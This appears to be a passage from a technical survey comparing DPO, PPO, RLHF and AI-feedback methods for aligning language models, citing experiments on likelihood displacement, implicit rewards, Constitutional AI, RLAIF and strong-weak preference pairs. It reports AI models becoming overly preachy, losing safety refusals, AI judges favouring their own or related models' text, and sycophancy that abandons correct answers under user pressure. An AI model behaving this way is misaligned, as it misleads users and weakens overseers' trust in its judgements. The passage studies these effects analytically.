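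Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, offer a proof that DPO allows every policy that PPO can reach, plus some that PPO cannot. In their example, the preference data shows only that A beats B, and the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero. A policy trained with RLHF can then never produce C, but a policy that produces C 90% of the time can minimise the DPO loss. Language models, however, give every answer some probability, so PPO could also learn to favour C if a reward model trained only on A and B overrated it.

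In practice, PPO and DPO differ in which of the permitted policies they find. During PPO, the policy can generate an answer that is missing from the preference data, and the reward model and KL penalty then apply to it. DPO trains only on the recorded answers, so a missing answer's probability can grow without either check. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one missing answer from 11% to 23%. PPO kept such answers rare, even though its reward model had overrated some of them.

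### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make even the preferred answer less likely. Its loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, including when both become less likely. This drop in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while that of "Yes" rose.

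This happens because a model represents each word as a vector and gives a word a high probability when its vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on this pair pushes the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, such as the sense of refusal, and the remaining direction may line up better with "Yes" than with "No".

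The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. Because the model was already fairly safe, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of pairs, and a reward model ranked those. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. IPO also caused displacement in the paper's experiments.

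To find the harmful pairs, the researchers derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the winning and losing answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = s_w\cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Pairs of two refusals tended to score higher than pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

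Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where direct methods have worked well. Rafailov and colleagues expect some decline in the probability of preferred answers when the reference model has already learned to imitate them, since any movement away from that model tends to make those answers less likely. In their summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as the probability of preferred answers fell.

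Neither reply accounts for the refusal experiment, in which training on preferred refusals made the model less safe. But the experiment did not include RLHF on the same pairs, and a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between refusals might also have scored compliant answers wrongly. It would at least have scored those answers once the policy began to produce them.

### PPO against DPO on language models

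Xu and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. When training started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the PPO-trained model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the DPO-trained model 55.4%.

Much of this gap came from the data. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made its answers much less helpful. On another dataset of human preferences, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied.

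PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. On introductory programming problems, training with a basic version of PPO lowered the score of a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the feedback signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised the score to 44.4%. Earlier experiments in which DPO beat PPO may therefore have used a weak version of PPO.

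The most striking result is in competition programming, where PPO solved 22.4% of problems, DPO solved none, and the fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2%. But PPO's reward there came from running each program on test cases, so the result shows the value of trying out new programs and getting accurate feedback. It is not evidence that a reward model learned from preferences improves alignment.

### How implicit rewards generalise

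Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* For each of six starting models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, they trained both kinds of reward on the same pairs with the same loss. They then measured how often each reward ranked the better of two new answers higher, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
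|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and sometimes better when the subject changed. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym, so training on one phrasing can reduce the reward for another.

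In a small controlled experiment, models learned to prefer four phrases expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards lag because the policy must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, even though the policy generated no valid routes.

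These results make it plausible that what a model learns depends more on the wording of its training examples under DPO than under RLHF. But they measure how a reward ranks answers, not what the policy writes. In the 2024 over-optimisation experiments, the accuracy of the implicit reward was not clearly related to win rates among models of the same size.

### What on-policy data adds

If DPO falls short because it never trains on the policy's own answers, fresh data should help. Iterative DPO adds this data in rounds, with a reward model labelling the policy's new answers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on SafeRLHF, this raised the safety rate to 99.9%, level with PPO, but the model was still less helpful than PPO's. Iterative DPO scored −2.96 for helpfulness and PPO scored +1.69, on a scale where the dataset developers' own model scores zero.

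On-policy data is not sufficient for safety either. The model in the refusal experiment had written its own training pairs before DPO began, and its refusal rate still fell sharply. Those pairs came from a single round, so the experiment does not show whether regular relabelling would have caught the problem.

Iterative DPO uses both a separate reward model and new answers, so it is hard to tell which is responsible for the improvement. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate their effects. They labelled preference pairs with a "gold" reward model, then gave the same data to ordinary and iterative DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO won more often, even though its reward model had learned from the same pairs and so added no new information about people's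 preferences.

Zhang and colleagues found that the separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit one and judged newly generated answers more accurately. They then trained a policy on the separate model's probabilities for the existing pairs, without generating new answers. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. Much of the benefit of iteration may come from a separate model smoothing the labels. However, the gold standard was itself a reward model, which may have favoured another model of the same kind.

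### Inspecting and reusing the reward

Razin and colleagues list several uses for a separate reward model beyond the training run that produced it, including filtering data, labelling pairs for direct methods and choosing the best of several answers when a model is in use. An implicit reward can serve some of these purposes, but computing it requires running both the policy and the reference model. It is also sensitive to wording, which makes it less reliable for scoring new answers to familiar kinds of prompt.

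Removing the reward model also changes when developers can test the reward. In RLHF, they can run tests like those of Shapira and colleagues on the reward model before they train any policy on it. If the finished policy flatters users, the same tests help to show whether the reward or the later optimisation caused this. In DPO, the implicit reward forms only as the policy trains, in the same network as the policy. Developers can still test the policy's behaviour directly, and they need to under either method because a sound reward model does not guarantee a sound policy.

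## AI feedback: cheaper labels or different judgements

Unlike direct methods, AI feedback changes who judges the answers. If an AI labeller's judgements matched people's exactly, only the price of a label would change.

### Comparing answers by written principles

The idea comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a chatbot to decline harmful requests without being evasive, using no human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

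Training began with a model that had learned only to be helpful. It answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote them. For example, when a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. In its revised answer, it described using the neighbour's wifi this way as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

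Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers to a separate feedback model as a multiple-choice question, together with one of the principles. They used its probabilities for the two options as the label, so a label could be 0.7 to 0.3 rather than 1 to 0. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The researchers trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still decided what counted as helpful.

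Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make the goal of training easier to see. RLHF typically relies on tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can summarise their combined effect. Anyone can read 16 principles, and developers can change them without collecting new human labels. After too much training, some models became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

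The labels depend on both the principles and how the feedback model interprets words in them such as "harmful" and "ethical", and that interpretation comes from the model's training. The researchers chose the principles ad hoc and recommend that a larger group of people redevelop them.

### RLAIF step by step

Constitutional AI did not directly test AI labels against human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran that comparison at Google on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, a small language model, and the main AI labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L. Their procedure for summaries was as follows:

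1. The labeller receives instructions on what makes a good summary, then a post and two summaries. It writes an explanation of which is better. The researchers add this explanation to the prompt and end it with "Preferred Summary=".
2. Instead of asking for a written verdict, they read the probabilities that the labeller gives to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text, and rescale them to add up to 1.
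3. They swap the two summaries, repeat the process and average the results. If summary A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.7.
4. They train a reward model on these soft labels. If $q$ is the label for A, the loss is $-q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$, which is lowest when the reward model also gives A a probability of $q$ of winning.
5. The policy then learns to earn a high reward under a KL penalty, through a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO.

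Swapping the order of the two answers matters because a labeller's choice depends partly on which answer comes first. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56%.

A variant called direct RLAIF has no reward model. The labeller scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the reward is based on the average score under the labeller's probabilities:

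$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the labeller assigns a probability of 50% to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the weighted average is 7.7, which the researchers rescale to between −1 and 1. The direct variant has no reward model to go out of date as the policy changes, but the labeller has to score every answer the policy generates.

Human evaluators compared the trained policies with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named:

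| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with same-size labeller against baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Direct RLAIF against baseline | 74% | 66% |

RLAIF and RLHF were statistically tied on both tasks. In harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost \$0.06 and a human label \$0.67 at 2023 prices.

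Some of the gain may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one, because the main labeller was much larger than the policy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes work suggesting that many of RLAIF's gains come from distillation. Distillation cannot explain all of the gain, because the labeller of the same size as the policy also produced a clear improvement. In the direct variant for helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model.

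Length explains another part. RLAIF's summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF's 161, against 132 for the baseline. Correcting statistically for length lowered their win rates to 59% and 61%. RLAIF with the same-size labeller also scored 59%, so the larger labeller's apparent advantage disappeared.

### Better labels or a different standard?

The ties support the view that AI labels are a cheap substitute for human ones, and so does the labeller's agreement with human raters. That agreement reached 78% on summaries, compared with 73% to 77% between human raters. But the researchers measured the labeller's agreement only on pairs where the human rater was confident, which are probably easier to judge. Agreement was also lower on helpfulness (about 69%) and harmlessness (about 72%).

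New human evaluators rated the policy trained with AI labels 12 points higher on harmlessness than the one trained with human labels. If AI labels were merely a substitute, the two policies should have scored about the same. But the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting held-out human judgements of harm, with 69.7% accuracy against 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. Either the original human labels were noisy and the AI labeller applied the same standard more consistently, or the AI labeller applied a different standard that happened to be closer to the new evaluators'.

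For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used human harm labels from a period when workers simply chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies. The people who evaluated the finished models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore evaluated by a different standard from the one used to train it.

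Lee and colleagues used human labels from the same Anthropic project, but evasiveness cannot easily explain their gap. Their evaluators only marked each answer as harmless or harmful, and an evasive reply would normally pass. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, and the researchers did not report how helpful these policies were. The AI labeller's instructions, to pick the more harmful of two answers, were also close to the evaluators' question. The 88% shows that AI labels prepared the policy well for this test, but not that they captured human values better. A cleaner experiment would have people relabel the training pairs under the AI labeller's instructions, then train a policy on the new labels.

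### What the policy can inherit from its labeller

Critics of AI feedback worry that the policy will inherit the labeller's biases and blind spots. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training may amplify these flaws, and that repeated rounds could make them harder to find. The GRAPE survey describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. If 60% of people prefer answer A but a labeller favours the longer answer B 60% of the time, a million labels will still favour B. Human feedback can also be biased, as the evidence on sycophancy and rater error shows.

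Length bias also appeared in the development of Olmo 3. Geng and Lambert recall in their slides *Research in the Wild* (2026) that preference training improved the model's scores on hallucination tests, but its answers seemed to contain more hallucinations. They attribute this discrepancy to length bias.

Labellers can favour their own writing too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged anonymous texts by all three. Gemini chose its own text 45.3% of the time, while the other two chose Gemini's only 7% to 12% of the time. Names had an even stronger effect. Support for Claude's text fell from 60% under its true name to about 18% when it was attributed to Gemini. Developers can remove names before a labeller sees the texts, but a familiar style is much harder to hide.

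The favouritism extends to related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used the same three as judges. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of that rate and another judge's. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the excess was 24% for students based on Mistral 7B and 28% for those based on Qwen 2.5 14B. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. These experiments concern evaluation rather than training labels, but the same bias could affect labels whenever the labeller is related to a model that wrote one of the answers. Developers could then miss the effect if they test the policy with a related judge.

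Human labels could in principle correct such biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a large set of AI labels alongside a smaller set of human labels, and defines bias as any difference between the two sources' preference probabilities. Pooling the labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both kinds, the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. Correcting bias also requires treating the human labels as the standard, which the harmlessness results show is not always straightforward.

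### Preference data written and judged by models

Language models now both write and rate the answers in much of the data used for DPO. UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, contains answers from many models and a language model's ratings of them. The Tülu 3 developers used a similar method, which *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. They gave 271,000 prompts to a pool of strong models and had GPT-4o score the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the winner and a lower-scoring one the loser. The scoring cost about \$10,000, or less than four cents a prompt.

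AI judges also give rewards during reinforcement learning, much as in direct RLAIF. For open-ended chat, *Olmo 3* uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1. A rubric reward divides such a score into written criteria, often specific to the prompt. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would earn 7 out of 10. Like a constitution, a rubric makes the goal explicit and easy to revise. But a judge still decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the policy earns no reward for qualities that the rubric leaves out.

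### Pairs that no rater compares

Geng and colleagues used no judge. They had Qwen 2.5 3B write every winning answer and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every losing one, on the assumption that the larger model is usually better. DPO on these pairs matched Tülu 3's performance across 11 benchmarks, although neither Qwen model was stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. Training a stronger model to imitate weak models' winning answers tended to make it worse. The researchers concluded that the difference between two answers can matter more than the quality of either.

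In a smaller experiment, a Llama model that normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer was trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred one had 3 headings and the other had 2. Training it to imitate the 3-heading answers reduced its average to 4.4 headings, but DPO raised the average to 81 because the model learned to add headings rather than to write three. Training on pairs can therefore push a model far beyond its examples in whatever direction the pairs differ.

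Olmo 3's strong-weak pairs, generated by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, follow this method. The developers adopted it for their reasoning model partly because few open reasoning models were available for a varied pool. For the ordinary chat version, they added pairs chosen by a GPT judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. Geng and Lambert report that Hugging Face's developers arrived at a similar setup for SmolLM3, a small open model.

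The labels on such pairs extend the developers' preference for one model to every difference between the two models. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models would write an answer, the reward that best predicts the labels is $\log[p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x)]$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

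The best policy therefore shifts towards anything the strong model produces more often than the weak one, whether that is sound reasoning or a formatting style.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well such a habit predicts the labels. If the strong model shows it in a share $p_c$ of answers and the weak model in a share $p_r$, a guess based on the habit alone is right with probability

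$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the strong model's answer is always labelled the winner, and the strong model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 30%. Choosing the answer with headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, then picks the winner 75% of the time, however many pairs the developers collect. With a varied pool of models and a judge that ignores style, headings no longer consistently mark the winner. Real judges don't ignore style entirely, so a pool only reduces the problem.

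In their experiments, judged data from many models raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Using more models without a judge closed part of the gap for most of the models they trained. These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' result on Tülu 3. The two teams trained different models on different prompts, so the cause is uncertain, but a strong-weak pair evidently can't reliably replace a judge.

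The habits can also be harmful. Qwen3 32B abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, training Olmo 3 on pairs from these two models raised its rate of this sycophancy from 12% to 35%. Training with the reversed labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. KTO and IPO produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO from the same data.

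Inspecting the pairs would not have revealed the problem, because when exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer lost about 89% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an automated method had flagged as likely causes did not reduce sycophancy. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the result held for a second model family. Tülu 3's original GPT-judged data had slightly reduced sycophancy, and replacing it with strong-weak pairs more than doubled the rate. The researchers suggest that having a judge choose among answers from many models limits the effect because no single sycophantic model writes all the winning answers.
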